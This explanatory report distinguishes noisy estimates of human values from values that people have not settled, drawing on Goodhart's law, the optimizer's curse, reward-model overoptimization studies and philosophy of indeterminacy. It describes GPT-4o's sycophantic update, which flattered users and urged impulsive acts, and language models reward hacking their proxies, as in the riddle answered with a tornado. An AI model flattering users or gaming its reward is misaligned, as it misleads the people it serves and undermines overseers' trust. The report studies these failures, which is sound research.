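# Unknown values and unsettled values: two reasons for an AI optimizer to be cautious

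## What are the two reasons for caution?

An optimizer is a system that searches many options and picks the one that scores best by some measure. For example, a car's route planner compares many routes and returns the quickest. Developers of AI systems such as ChatGPT do the same on a far larger scale, scoring a model's answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers become more common.

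An optimizer meant to improve health, education or advice needs a proxy, a measurable score that stands in for what people value. Exam results, for example, are a proxy for learning. AI safety researchers ask when an optimizer should pass up the highest-scoring option, perhaps by choosing a more modest one or by asking someone first. There are two reasons to do so, and they are easy to confuse. One is that the proxy may be a poor estimate of what people value. The other is that people may have no settled view of the outcome, so the proxy has nothing to estimate.

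### Proxies and Goodhart's law

The usual argument for caution starts from Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed in a 1975 article on monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. In the popular version, a measure that becomes a target stops being a good measure.

In England, for example, the government required ambulance services to reach 75% of possibly life-threatening calls within 8 minutes. From 2002 it also published star ratings, and a chief executive whose service got no stars could lose the job. Evidence supported the target. Among Scottish cardiac arrest patients whom crews reached within 14 minutes, 6% survived to leave hospital, and researchers estimated that arriving within 8 or 5 minutes would raise this to between 8% and 10%.

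Bevan and Hamblin (2009), in *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, report that three services met the target in the year before the ratings and 26 of 31 met it in 2004–05. But inspectors found that staff at around a third of services had "corrected" response times by hand, and one service's records had a sharp spike of arrivals at 8 minutes. The inspectors estimated that even the most extreme corrections had raised reported performance by at most 6%, against gains of up to 20% since 1999, so the ambulances did get faster, though by less than the reported figures showed.

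Falsified records need a dishonest person. As Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, pointed out, a proxy can fail without one. Two of their four mechanisms need only a search for high scores. In "regressional" Goodhart, the proxy M equals the goal G plus random noise:

M = G + noise

An option with a very high proxy score M probably has a high true value G, but its score probably also includes lucky noise, so G predictably falls short of M. In "extremal" Goodhart, the search reaches conditions unlike those in which anyone checked the proxy. For example, if a wind gauge reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for, a formula that links measured wind to damage will fail in the worst storms.

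A close match between proxy and goal gives limited protection because strong optimization amplifies small differences between them, as *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of problems in the theory of agents, points out. Some researchers go further and call human value "fragile", meaning that a world optimized for a slightly altered description of human values would be worthless by the standard of the original values. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) traces this view to Eliezer Yudkowsky.

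All of these arguments rely on the existence of G, a true value for every possible state of the world, which a better proxy would track more closely. That assumption is safe in the ambulance and flattering chatbot cases, but much less safe for questions that people have never had to answer.

### A verdict that someone measured badly

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model that powered ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

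According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), training had combined several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. This signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong. But users sometimes favor agreeable answers, and the company's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main signal that had limited sycophancy. Most tests before the launch looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers thought the behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway.

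OpenAI already had a verdict on this behavior. Its published guidelines for its models discouraged sycophancy, and it rejected the update within days of seeing it in wide use. The problem was estimation error, the gap between an estimated value and an existing human verdict. More clicks of the same sort would not have closed the gap, since they favored agreeable answers, but another kind of evidence could have. In a shorter notice, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI admitted to focusing too much on short-term feedback and promised to give long-term satisfaction heavy weight.

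An optimizer can allow for estimation error by being pessimistic, that is, by scoring an option below its estimated value because the estimate may be wrong. Pessimism matters more when the optimizer searches more options, because the top-scoring options tend to be those whose values were overestimated (the "optimizer's curse"). If estimation error is the only reason for pessimism, the optimizer should become less pessimistic as the evidence improves.

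### A verdict that nobody has reached

In *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* (2019), the alignment researcher Stuart Armstrong argued that AI differs from the standard Goodhart story. In that story, a company's owner and manager both know roughly what the owner wants, but they use the share price because success is hard to measure. Armstrong wrote that what people want from an AI is hard to define.

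His own example, a robot crossing a grid, is still fairly mild. The robot loses 1 point per turn and 100 points for running over a baby. It avoids the baby but crushes vases, which people turn out to value too. Nobody had listed the vases in advance, but when asked afterward, people know what they think of them.

In a follow-up, Armstrong imagined a person for whom asking does not help. This person has never thought seriously about population ethics, the branch of philosophy that compares outcomes with different numbers of people at different levels of well-being. Someone runs a hundred "reasonable" simulations of the person learning about the subject, each with a slightly different presentation, and asks for the person's opinion at the end. The person endorses total utilitarianism in 45 runs, average utilitarianism in 15, and some compromise between them in 40.

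*Population Ethics*, an article from an online introduction to utilitarianism, gives formulas for such views. Let N be the number of people and Q their average well-being. A world's score is N × Q on the total view and Q on the average view. One family of compromises uses Q × f(N), where f rises with N but levels off, so that each additional person adds less than the one before. The table shows the scores of five imaginary worlds, using f(N) = N / (N + 100) as an example.

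| World | Total view | Average view | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 people at well-being 10 | 1,000 | 10 | 5.0 |
| 100 people at well-being 11 | 1,100 | 11 | 5.5 |
| 200 people at well-being 8 | 1,600 | 8 | 5.3 |
| 1,000 people at well-being 10 | 10,000 | 10 | 9.1 |
| 2,000 people at well-being 8 | 16,000 | 8 | 7.6 |

All three views count raising a hundred people's well-being from 10 to 11 as an improvement. They differ on doubling the population while well-being drops from 10 to 8, which is better on the total view and worse on the average view. On the compromise view, it is better starting from 100 people but worse starting from 1,000.

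Suppose an optimizer acting for Armstrong's person can turn the world of 1,000 into the world of 2,000. If it takes the most common answer, total utilitarianism, as the person's view, it makes the change. If it counts the runs for and against the change, it finds 45 in favor and 55 opposed, and does nothing. Both procedures use all the data, and neither contains a mistake. The optimizer could also put the three views on a common scale and add them, with weights of 45, 15 and 40 or with equal weights, or it could use a smoothed minimum, which gives the most weight to the view under which an outcome scores lowest. Armstrong listed all of these options and considered them valid, because the example doesn't determine how to resolve the split. Even though the person's possible opinions are completely known, someone must still decide what the person's view is.

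One could ask the person how to resolve the split, or which of the hundred presentations they trust most. Armstrong set such higher-order preferences aside, remarking that they probably suffer from the same ambiguity. The split also depends on which presentations count as "reasonable", so whoever picks the hundred has already influenced it.

### The complete-information test

Armstrong used the example to separate three things. *Uncertainty* is the AI's ignorance of something in the world, which further knowledge can remove. *Fuzziness* is how the AI handles ambiguity between categories that matter to people's preferences, such as whether it rounds 45-15-40 to a single view or keeps a blend. A blend looks just like the hedged goal of an AI that does not know which view is correct, but no amount of knowledge will turn it into a single view. *Extrapolation choices*, which include fuzziness,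 are all the decisions that determine how a system extends a limited set of examples to new cases.

Image recognition involves such choices too. Engineers who train a program to recognize dogs decide how large to make the network, which photos to include, and whether the program may treat an ambiguous picture as ambiguous. Each decision changes what the program counts as a dog in cases the labeled photos don't settle. By 2022 Armstrong was working on this problem under the name "concept extrapolation". One example in the AXRP podcast episode *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong* (2022) is whether a new combination of sausage and bread counts as a hot dog.

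In the comments under his first essay, Armstrong also wrote that fuzziness, unlike uncertainty, remains even if one knows everything about the universe, logic and human brains. We can therefore test any reason for caution by asking whether it would still apply if the optimizer had complete information about the world and about people, including what they would say under any circumstances.

Full information would remove the doubt about the ambulances, since anyone who knew when each crew arrived and which patients lived could ignore the doctored records. It would also remove the doubt about GPT-4o, since full knowledge of how users fare with a flattering chatbot would correct the clicks. The doubt about Armstrong's person would remain, because that example assumes complete information from the start. A verdict is unsettled in this sense when everything true of people leaves open how an outcome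 should be valued. Philosophers call such cases indeterminate, though some hold that even vague questions have exact answers that nobody can know. *Population Ethics and Indeterminacy* notes that on this view only uncertainty remains.

Nobody can run the test. A single case can also involve both reasons for caution. Before the simulations, the optimizer does not know how the person's answers will divide. If the runs are independent, its estimate of the 45% share has a standard error of about 16 percentage points after 10 runs, 5 points after 100 and half a point after 10,000. This estimation error shrinks as runs are added, but the division between the three views remains.

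### Readings and the familiar range

The three views in the table are examples of what this report calls readings. A reading is a complete way of scoring outcomes that agrees with every verdict people have settled. The average view, for example, implies that a world containing one person in agony would improve if a million others joined them in very slightly milder agony. Anyone who firmly rejects this has settled a verdict that the average view contradicts, so for them it is no longer a reading. Armstrong's person has not yet settled that verdict, so for them the average view is still a reading.

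The familiar range is the set of outcomes on which all readings roughly agree. With a fixed number of people, the three formulas rank worlds in the same order, so raising everyone's well-being from 10 to 11 is within the range, but doubling the population while somewhat lowering well-being is not. Charlie Steiner's essay *Goodhart: Endgame* applies the same idea to human preferences in general. Several models of what a person wants can fit all the facts about that person but disagree about situations far from ordinary life.

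Under the total view, an optimizer can raise its score without limit by adding people, as long as average well-being stays above zero. It therefore always has an incentive to move toward extremely large populations. This looks like extremal Goodhart, where a search also ends up in states far from ordinary ones. But extremal Goodhart, unlike this case, assumes that there is a correct value the proxy misses.

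Wei Dai, commenting on Armstrong's essay, objected that an AI that never resolves its fuzziness could waste astronomical resources on values that people might have but do not. Armstrong accepted this loss to avoid a likely disaster, and added that he thought extra resources matter less and less to human values. Dai measures the waste against people's real values, but the imagined person has no real values about population size. The objection can be restated for that case: an optimizer that blends three readings may do worse by each of them than one that served that reading alone. Caution about unsettled verdicts therefore has a drawback too, and more data will not reduce it.

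Current AI systems are not good at noticing which situation they are in. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, made a similar distinction between problems where information about preferences is incomplete and problems where no solution exists under the standard rules for combining many people's preferences. Leading language models systematically failed to tell determined cases from undetermined ones, even when they only had to verify an answer. The training data may not help, because according to *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), the people who supply preference data generally have to pick one of two options. They cannot answer that the two are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The data therefore don't distinguish a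 forced pick between incomparable options from a considered judgment that one is better.

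## Why does caution about noisy estimates fade with data?

Suppose for now that people have a settled verdict on every option, so the only difficulty is measuring it. An optimizer still has reason to be cautious, even when its estimates are right on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

### Why the winner disappoints

An optimizer is choosing among ten options, each worth exactly 0. It has one estimate of each option, equal to the true value plus independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is as likely to be too low as too high. But the optimizer picks the option with the highest estimate, which is too low only if all ten are, a 1 in 1,024 chance. The highest estimate is 1.54 on average, so the optimizer overestimates the value of its choice by an average of 1.54.

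The gap widens as the number of options grows. If Φ(x) is the probability that one noise draw falls below x, the probability that all N draws do is Φ(x) to the power N. For 1,000 options, this probability reaches one half at about x = 3.2, and the average highest estimate is 3.24. The growth is slow, since the average never exceeds √(2 ln N). For a million options, it is about 4.9.

Equal options are an extreme case. Smith and Winkler also simulated three options with different true values. The average disappointment was 0.85 when all three were equal, 0.54 when their values were one standard deviation of noise apart, and 0.07 when they were three apart. In that last case the optimizer chose the best option 98% of the time. These figures come from Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*. The original article gave 0.22 instead of 0.54 because of a simulation error,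 so disappointment shrinks more slowly than it first reported as the true values move apart.

If the optimizer averages n independent judgments of each option, the standard deviation of the error drops from 1 to 1/√n, and the overestimate shrinks by the same factor. The table shows the average overestimate when all options are worth 0.

| Options compared | 1 judgment each | 4 judgments each | 100 judgments each |
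|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.15 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.32 |

An optimizer that goes from 10 options to 1,000 needs about 4.4 times as many judgments of each option (3.24 divided by 1.54, squared) to keep the overestimate the same. Because it has 100 times as many options, it needs about 440 times as many judgments in total. Developers of AI systems can't pay people to judge every possible output, so they collect judgments on a small sample and train a model to predict the rest.

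### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Suppose the true values of the options vary around an average of 0 with variance T, the prior variance, and each judgment adds noise with variance S. If n judgments of an option average x, the best guess at its true value is

corrected estimate = x × T / (T + S/n)

The variance of the averages across options is T + S/n, where T comes from real differences and S/n from noise. The correction multiplies each estimate by the share that comes from real differences, T/(T + S/n). With T = S = 1, it halves an estimate based on one judgment, keeps 90% of one based on 9 and keeps 99% of one based on 99. In the example of ten worthless options, T is 0, so the correction always returns 0. If the prior average is not 0, the correction pulls the estimate toward that average instead.

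An analyst who doesn't know T can estimate it by subtracting S/n from the variance of the options' averages. This is the idea behind hierarchical Bayesian analysis, which Smith and Winkler used. So did a parallel paper published a year later, according to *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by one of that paper's authors. The method is still in use. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, apply shrinkage to A/B tests, the randomized trials that companies run on changes to their products. Companies launch the changes that did best in testing, so their measured benefits tend to be too high.

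If every option has the same prior, noise and number of judgments, the correction multiplies every estimate by the same factor. The ranking doesn't change, so the optimizer makes the same choice but predicts a lower value for it. The correction still matters if acting uses resources, since the corrected estimates may be too low to justify any option.

The correction changes which action the optimizer picks only when some estimates are noisier than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, an article on AI alignment, gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $2. The other five are worth −$20 each, and their estimates have a standard deviation of $100. The highest estimate will be about $12 among the good actions and about $96 among the bad ones, so an optimizer that takes the estimates at face value picks a bad action about 90%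 of the time. A prior that fits these ten actions has an average of −$5 and a standard deviation of $15. Correcting with this prior lowers the $96 estimate to about −$3, because the correction keeps only 2% of its distance from the average. The $12 estimate barely changes, so the optimizer picks a good action.

Arbital also points out that this remedy depends on the prior and the noise variances being correct. If someone had recorded the noise of a bad action as $2 by mistake, its $96 estimate would shrink only to $94. A wide search is likely to find such mistakes because they produce high scores.

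### Subtracting a margin

A stricter rule scores each option by its estimate minus k standard errors, where the designer chooses k. The standard error is the typical size of the error in an estimate, here √(S/n). Suppose k is 2 and S is 1. An option with an estimate of 1.5 from a single judgment scores −0.5. It loses to an option with an estimate of 1.0 from 100 judgments, which scores 0.8. If people judge the first option 99 more times and its average stays at 1.5, it scores 1.3 and wins. The amount subtracted, like the overestimate, shrinks as 1/√n.

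*Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) proves what this rule guarantees when a learner must rely on a fixed set of past data, such as hospital records, and cannot try anything new. In the paper's simplest case, some actions appear many times in the data and others only once or twice. A learner that picks the action with the highest average reward may well pick a rare one, because a small sample can have a very high average by luck.

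Write Γ(a) for the margin on action a, and suppose the margins are wide enough that every estimate lies within Γ(a) of the truth. The guarantee then takes three steps:

1. The chosen action is worth at least its score (its estimate minus its margin).
2. Its score is at least as high as the best action's score, or the rule would have chosen the best action.
3. The best action's score is at most 2Γ(best) below its true value, with one Γ for the error in the estimate and one for the margin.

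The chosen action is therefore worth at most 2Γ(best) less than the best one. The margins on the other actions don't affect this bound, so the data need to cover only the best action well. For a chain of decisions, the loss is at most twice the sum of the margins along the path the best strategy would take. In problems with a certain linear structure, the loss falls as 1/√K if the data cover this path well, where K is the number of recorded runs. Jin and colleagues also proved that in such problems no other method can do much better with the same data.

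This guarantee has two drawbacks. If the best action hardly appears in the data, Γ(best) is large and the rule may choose a mediocre action that appears often. And k must grow with the number of options, because all the margins must hold at once. For a 95% chance that they do, k must be about 2.8 for 10 options and about 4 for 1,000.

Similar results hold when the data consist of people's choices between two answers. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, recount a 2023 proof by Banghua Zhu and colleagues that a system that optimizes the ordinary best fit to such comparisons can fail where one that optimizes a pessimistic fit succeeds, provided that the data cover the right answers.

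Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, tried a version of the rule on a language model. They used best-of-N sampling, in which the language model writes N answers to a question, a reward model trained on human judgments scores each one, and the user gets the top-scoring answer. A reward model has no simple count of judgments per answer, so they needed a substitute for the standard error. They trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activity on typical answers. The network's error is large on unusual answers, so they subtracted a multiple of that error from the reward model's score. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on three reasoning tests, at the best N for each method and at the largest N, 512.

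| Test | Reward model alone, best N | Reward model alone, N = 512 | With penalty, best N | With penalty, N = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty helped on all three tests, although Yu and colleagues had trained the small network only on questions from GSM8K. On BigBench-Hard, ignoring the reward model and choosing the most typical answer worked even better, with 22.1% correct at N = 512. Unlike a true standard error, the penalty measures how unusual an answer is. The small network learns this without human labels, so collecting more human judgments would not by itself make the penalty fade.

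### What more comparisons did to reward models

The OpenAI paper *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reported the first careful measurements of how data affect over-optimization. Human judgments were too expensive for the number of measurements needed, so the researchers replaced them with scores from a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, always marking the higher-scoring answer as preferred. They kept 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, called proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or by reinforcement learning, which changes the language model itself, and tracked the gold score.

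The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For example, one prompt was a riddle about something that is full of holes but still holds water. Of 10 answers, the one with the highest proxy score was a sponge. Of 100 answers, it was a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34.

To measure how hard they had optimized, Gao and colleagues used the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original model's. With d as its square root, two formulas fit the gold score:

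- best-of-n: d × (α − β × d)
- reinforcement learning: d × (α − β × ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the gold score rises, and β sets how strongly further optimization lowers it. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

Noise of the kind Smith and Winkler studied cannot explain the fall in gold score. Gao and colleagues proved that with normally distributed values and independent normal noise, the expected gold score equals the proxy score times the shrinkage factor, so it should keep rising with the proxy, but more slowly. They attributed the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, because optimization produced answers unlike those in the proxy's training data.

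Training on more comparisons raised the gold score and reduced the gap between proxy and gold. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Above that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Repeating the same data made little difference. A proxy trained with four passes over 2,000 comparisons had a prediction error of 0.684, compared with 0.686 after a single pass and 0.693 for pure guessing. One pass over 8,000 different comparisons reduced the error to 0.655.

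The gold model scores every answer, so every answer in these experiments has a settled value. Gao and colleagues noted that they had left out another source of over-optimization, the mismatch between the labels and what people intend.

Gao and colleagues used models of the GPT-3 generation and found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad and colleagues supplied one in 2026. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, tested the proxies on 128 new prompts with 8,192 answers each, and recorded the highest gold score that best-of-N reached at any N.

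That peak grew in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. For the smallest proxy, √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. But ln M explained 99.0%, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, √(ln M) rises by only 40%. The trend held when Aouad and colleagues added enough noise to flip a third of the labels.

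The gain from optimizing grows slowly because of the same mathematics that underlies the optimizer's curse. If the true values of answers vary normally with standard deviation σ, the best of m answers lies on average at most σ√(2 ln m) above the mean. The formula that limits disappointment in the optimizer's curse also limits the real gain here. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, so the ceiling on the gain grows only as √(ln M), however one uses the data. Aouad and colleagues also proved that if every answer in a set is compared with every other, the gap in value between the most frequent winner and the truly best answer tends to zero as the set grows, even with noisy labels. Caution about the compared answers therefore fades with data, but the useful amount of search grows at most in proportion to M, so a developer who doubles the data can justify searching at most about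 twice as many candidates.

Searching further than the data justify is harmful as well as wasteful. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines a "hacking threshold", the amount of search beyond which more search distorts the output further without increasing true reward, and develops methods for stopping near it.

### Data must arrive where the optimizer searches

More judgments reduce errors only about outcomes like those that people judged. Suppose people's true verdict on an answer x hundred words long is 4x − x², which peaks at 4 for 200 words and drops to 0 at 400 words. People judge many answers of up to 200 words, spread evenly over that range, and a simple reward model fits the straight line 2x + 2/3 to the results. This line predicts 8.7 for a 400-word answer. A million more judgments of short answers would estimate the line more precisely, but the prediction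 for 400 words would still be wrong. Something similar happens in practice. Gao and colleagues saw optimized models write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style account of deep learning, calls the difference between a reward model's accuracy on its training data and its accuracy on the optimized system's outputs a "reward-model generalization gap".

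One solution is to collect judgments in rounds. After each round of optimization, people judge the new model's answers, and developers retrain the reward model on those judgments. Gao and colleagues predicted from their formula that splitting the optimization into k rounds would add β × d × ln k to the gold score. The gain comes entirely from the β term, so on this account fresh data reduce the damage from unfamiliar answers but not the ordinary noise.

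Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran four such rounds, again with a gold model in place of people. After one round, strong optimization drove the gold score below zero. After four rounds, the score stayed positive at the same strength. The best results came from training the reward model on the comparisons from all rounds and restarting the language model from its original state each time, since over-optimized models were hard to repair. Gains flattened after three rounds, and a small amount of over-optimization remained after the fourth whichever way they ran the process. Four rounds are too few to tell whether it would ever have disappeared.

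Accuracy on a fixed test set is a poor guide to whether the data cover the kind of outputs the optimizer will produce. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained some reward models to reason in writing before judging a short story and others to give a verdict at once. The reasoning judges were more accurate on a fixed set of human-written stories. But when the judges were used to train a story-writing model, those that answered at once led to better-rated stories in seven of eight matched settings. The new stories had drifted far from the human ones. In one setting, 94% of the stories from the best stage of training opened with the same line.

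The ratings came from a gold model that answers without reasoning first, which may have favored judges that do the same. A different model preferred the stories from those judges in only 42 of 80 comparisons, close to chance. One result avoids this problem because it compares only reasoning judges. A judge that Raychev and colleagues stopped training early, at 79.2% accuracy, was more useful for training than a later version at 82.3%.

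For very capable optimizers, the amount of data needed may be impractical to collect. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer who conveys preferences over outcomes to an AI, for instance through a set of human choices. The AI then optimizes a fixed objective based on those preferences. They measure in bits how much information the learned objective contains about the true one, and the data must contain at least that many bits. Under their conditions, a sufficiently capable AI causes a catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large number of bits. An incompetent AI with the same objective is harmless, and one with the right intermediate level of capability is useful. In this model, an optimizer can become so capable that no realistic amount of data would be enough, so limits on its search would have to stay in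 place.

### The model must be able to represent the verdicts

If people in the answer-length example judge answers spread evenly from 0 to 400 words, the data now cover everything the optimizer might choose. But the best straight line through their verdicts is flat, at a value of about 2.7 for every length. The line no longer pushes the optimizer toward long answers, but it cannot show that 200 words is best, however many judgments people add. A model that can also fit a curve would find the peak.

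Real reward models are far more flexible than a straight line, but their size still matters. With the amount of data held constant, larger proxies in Gao and colleagues' experiments allowed higher gold scores and a smaller β. Raychev and colleagues found that doubling a judge's size was associated with a gain of roughly 120 to 140 points on the Elo scale used in chess. The gains continued when the judge was already larger than the model it was training, although for reasoning judges they stopped between 8 and 14 billion parameters.

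A standard error measures how precisely the data determine the best line, not whether a line is the right shape, so it does not reveal this kind of failure. With enough judgments, the standard error approaches zero. An optimizer that subtracts k standard errors would then subtract almost nothing and still have no reason to prefer 200 words to 400.

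## When is a human verdict unsettled rather than unknown?

In the answer-length example, every answer has a true value, and the only problem is that a straight line cannot represent those values. Suppose instead that people have judged answers of up to 200 words and have no view of longer ones. Two different curves can then fit every judgment equally well but give different values for a 400-word answer. Neither value is wrong, because an answer of that length has no true value yet.

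The philosopher Robert Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, uses two cases to distinguish an unknown verdict from an unsettled one. At a party you told Mary that you would vote for her as party president, and you later learn that Fred's policies are much better. In the first case, you can't remember whether you promised, but a recording of the conversation would show whether you did. In the second, you remember every word, but the words were ambiguous, and you were neither clearly too drunk to make a promise nor clearly sober enough, so a recording would not settle whether you promised.

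### Vague concepts

The second version has no clear answer because "promise" is vague, meaning that it has borderline cases. But in many borderline cases the answer is only unknown. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a mother who can't tell by looking whether her son is obese. She can calculate his body mass index, and if that is inconclusive she can check a weight-for-height chart. The boy is an "absolute" borderline case only if no possible method of inquiry could answer the question. The problem then seems to lie in the concept of obesity, not in the tests.

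Vague words can easily make it unclear whether someone has met a moral obligation. Williams gives the examples of a contract to install a water pipe "safely" and a promise not to work at the weekend. But other values can settle what you should do. For example, if people accept a rule that borderline promises don't bind anyone, you aren't bound, even though it is still unclear whether you promised.

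The borderline zone usually has blurred edges too. For example, twilight lies between day and night, and nobody can say exactly when it begins. Some philosophers deny that borderline zones have blurred edges in general. If they do, the familiar range has no sharp edge, and people could not tell an optimizer exactly where their settled verdicts stop.

### Goods with no fixed rate of exchange

Sometimes each consideration is clear, but it is hard to weigh them against each other. Suppose you can give a box of goods to either an arts charity or a charity for homeless people. Williams, in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, supposes that the arts donation does 20 units of good for the arts and the other does 25 units of good by relieving suffering. Extreme weightings are clearly wrong, but any weight on the arts between 0.4 and 0.6 is acceptable, with the rest going to suffering. At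 0.4 the arts donation scores 8 and the homelessness donation 15. At 0.6 they score 12 and 10. The ranking reverses at a weight of about 0.56, and nothing makes the weights on one side of that point the correct ones.

Each acceptable weight is a reading, and more data will not reduce the number of acceptable weights. But the 20 and the 25 are estimates, so data can still decide the case. If the arts donation did 40 units of good, it would score higher at every acceptable weight, even at 0.4, where it would score 16 to the homelessness donation's 15. If the homelessness donation does 25 units of good, the choice is open only while the arts donation does between about 17 and 37.5.

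### Concepts stretched beyond the cases that formed them

John Locke imagined a prince and a cobbler who wake up with each other's memories. Is the man with the cobbler's body and the prince's memories now the prince? In ordinary life a person's body and memories stay together, so nobody has had to decide which of them makes someone the same person. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine thought either answer fits how people have used the words so far.

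The blogger Scott Alexander (2018), in *The Tails Coming Apart As Metaphor For Life*, argued that much of our moral vocabulary is like this. He began with the statistical fact that people with strong arms usually have a strong grip, but the person with the strongest arm rarely has the strongest grip. Similarly, which countries rank as happiest depends on the survey measure. Scandinavian countries do best when people rate their lives from 0 to 10, and Latin American countries do best when people report how much positive emotion they feel. African countries lead on how meaningful people find their lives, and Australia does well on avoiding depression.

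A child learns the word "happy" from easy examples, such as a millionaire with a loving family, who is happy, and a prisoner in chronic pain, who is not. These examples fit whether happiness means life satisfaction or positive emotion. Two children can therefore form slightly different concepts, agree on 99.9% of questions about happiness, and still disagree about whether Finland or Costa Rica is happier.

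Alexander thinks that people form their moral views in the same way. Utilitarians, religious believers and people who put moral rules first all approve of charity and condemn stealing from the poor, but they would want completely different things if they could rearrange the universe. He compares their moral systems to train lines in the San Francisco Bay Area that share a track from Balboa Park to West Oakland and then end up on opposite sides of the map. The shared track corresponds to the familiar range. He also noticed that the comparison with strength breaks down here. Someone with an extremely strong arm still has a good grip, but a believer would see a universe converted into euphoric nerve tissue as an abomination, not a second choice.

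Two people can disagree even when each has a verdict, so Alexander's more important example is himself. He feels that he has been following several lines at once, and each destination beyond the fork repels him. A commenter objected that someone with no underlying moral system ought to feel indifferent, not horrified. Another replied that a gut reaction is not yet a considered judgment, so a person can react strongly to both outcomes and still reach no judgment after careful thought. Alexander's horror places both destinations below the ordinary world, but it doesn't settle which of them is worse.

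Alexander added that the problem arises only for people who, like him, think morality depends on human moral concepts. If moral truth is independent of those concepts, one should just do what is right. An optimizer built to serve people's values could do that only if people wanted it to act on moral truth, whatever that turned out to be.

### The precision fallacy

Perhaps people are just being inconsistent, and an optimizer should serve the preferences they would have if they were rational. Some economists treat welfare this way. They find the consistent preferences that best fit a person's inconsistent choices and use those to define what is good for the person, a method called "preference purification". The philosopher Johanna Thoma argues in *The precision fallacy* (2026) that this method fails in principle, regardless of any problems with measurement.

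Her examples involve a renter choosing a flat. Flat A is small and tasteful, with a short commute, but far from nature. Flat B costs the same and is large, tacky and close to nature, with a long commute. The renter picks A one day and B the next, and each day would pay an extra euro for that day's choice. The renter then compares three more flats.

| Flat | Size | Commute | Nature |
|---|---|---|---|
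| C | Small | Medium | Close |
| D | Medium | Short | Far |
| E | Large | Long | Medium distance |

The renter prefers D to C because D is larger and has a shorter commute, E to D for size and nature, and C to E for commute and nature. These circular preferences violate expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice, and Thoma accepts that they are irrational. An estate agent who charged a fee for every change of mind could take the renter's money again and again.

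So the renter ought to break the circle, and reversing any one of the three preferences would do it. Reversing the preference for C over E gives the order E, D, C, which ranks the flats by size. Reversing E over D gives D, C, E, which ranks them by commute. Reversing D over C gives C, E, D, which ranks them by closeness to nature. Consistency alone doesn't determine which preference to reverse. The renter's desires may not either, if they leave open how much extra commuting a larger flat is worth. Thoma's "precision fallacy" is the step from "people ought to have precise preferences" to "there are precise preferences that measure their welfare".

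The renter need not be indifferent between C and D. Thoma asks us to imagine that D's building has flats of many sizes, the largest of which is clearly better than C. If the renter's preferences were precise, there would be an exact size at which a flat in that building became preferable to C, but the renter's attitudes need not determine one. A defender of precise preferences could also say that there is a consistent "inner rational agent" behind the muddled behavior. At least one of the renter's choices between A and B would then have gone against their better judgment. Thoma grants that this sometimes happens but finds it implausible as a general account.

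She supports this with arguments and examples, not experiments, and she accepts that some inconsistent choices are plain mistakes. Inconsistency alone therefore doesn't prove that a verdict is unsettled. But analysts who treat all inconsistency as error use their own values to decide what people really want, for example by assuming that shoppers really want the healthier snack. They may also push someone to stick with flat A when switching between A and B does that person no harm.

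### Does a person have one set of values?

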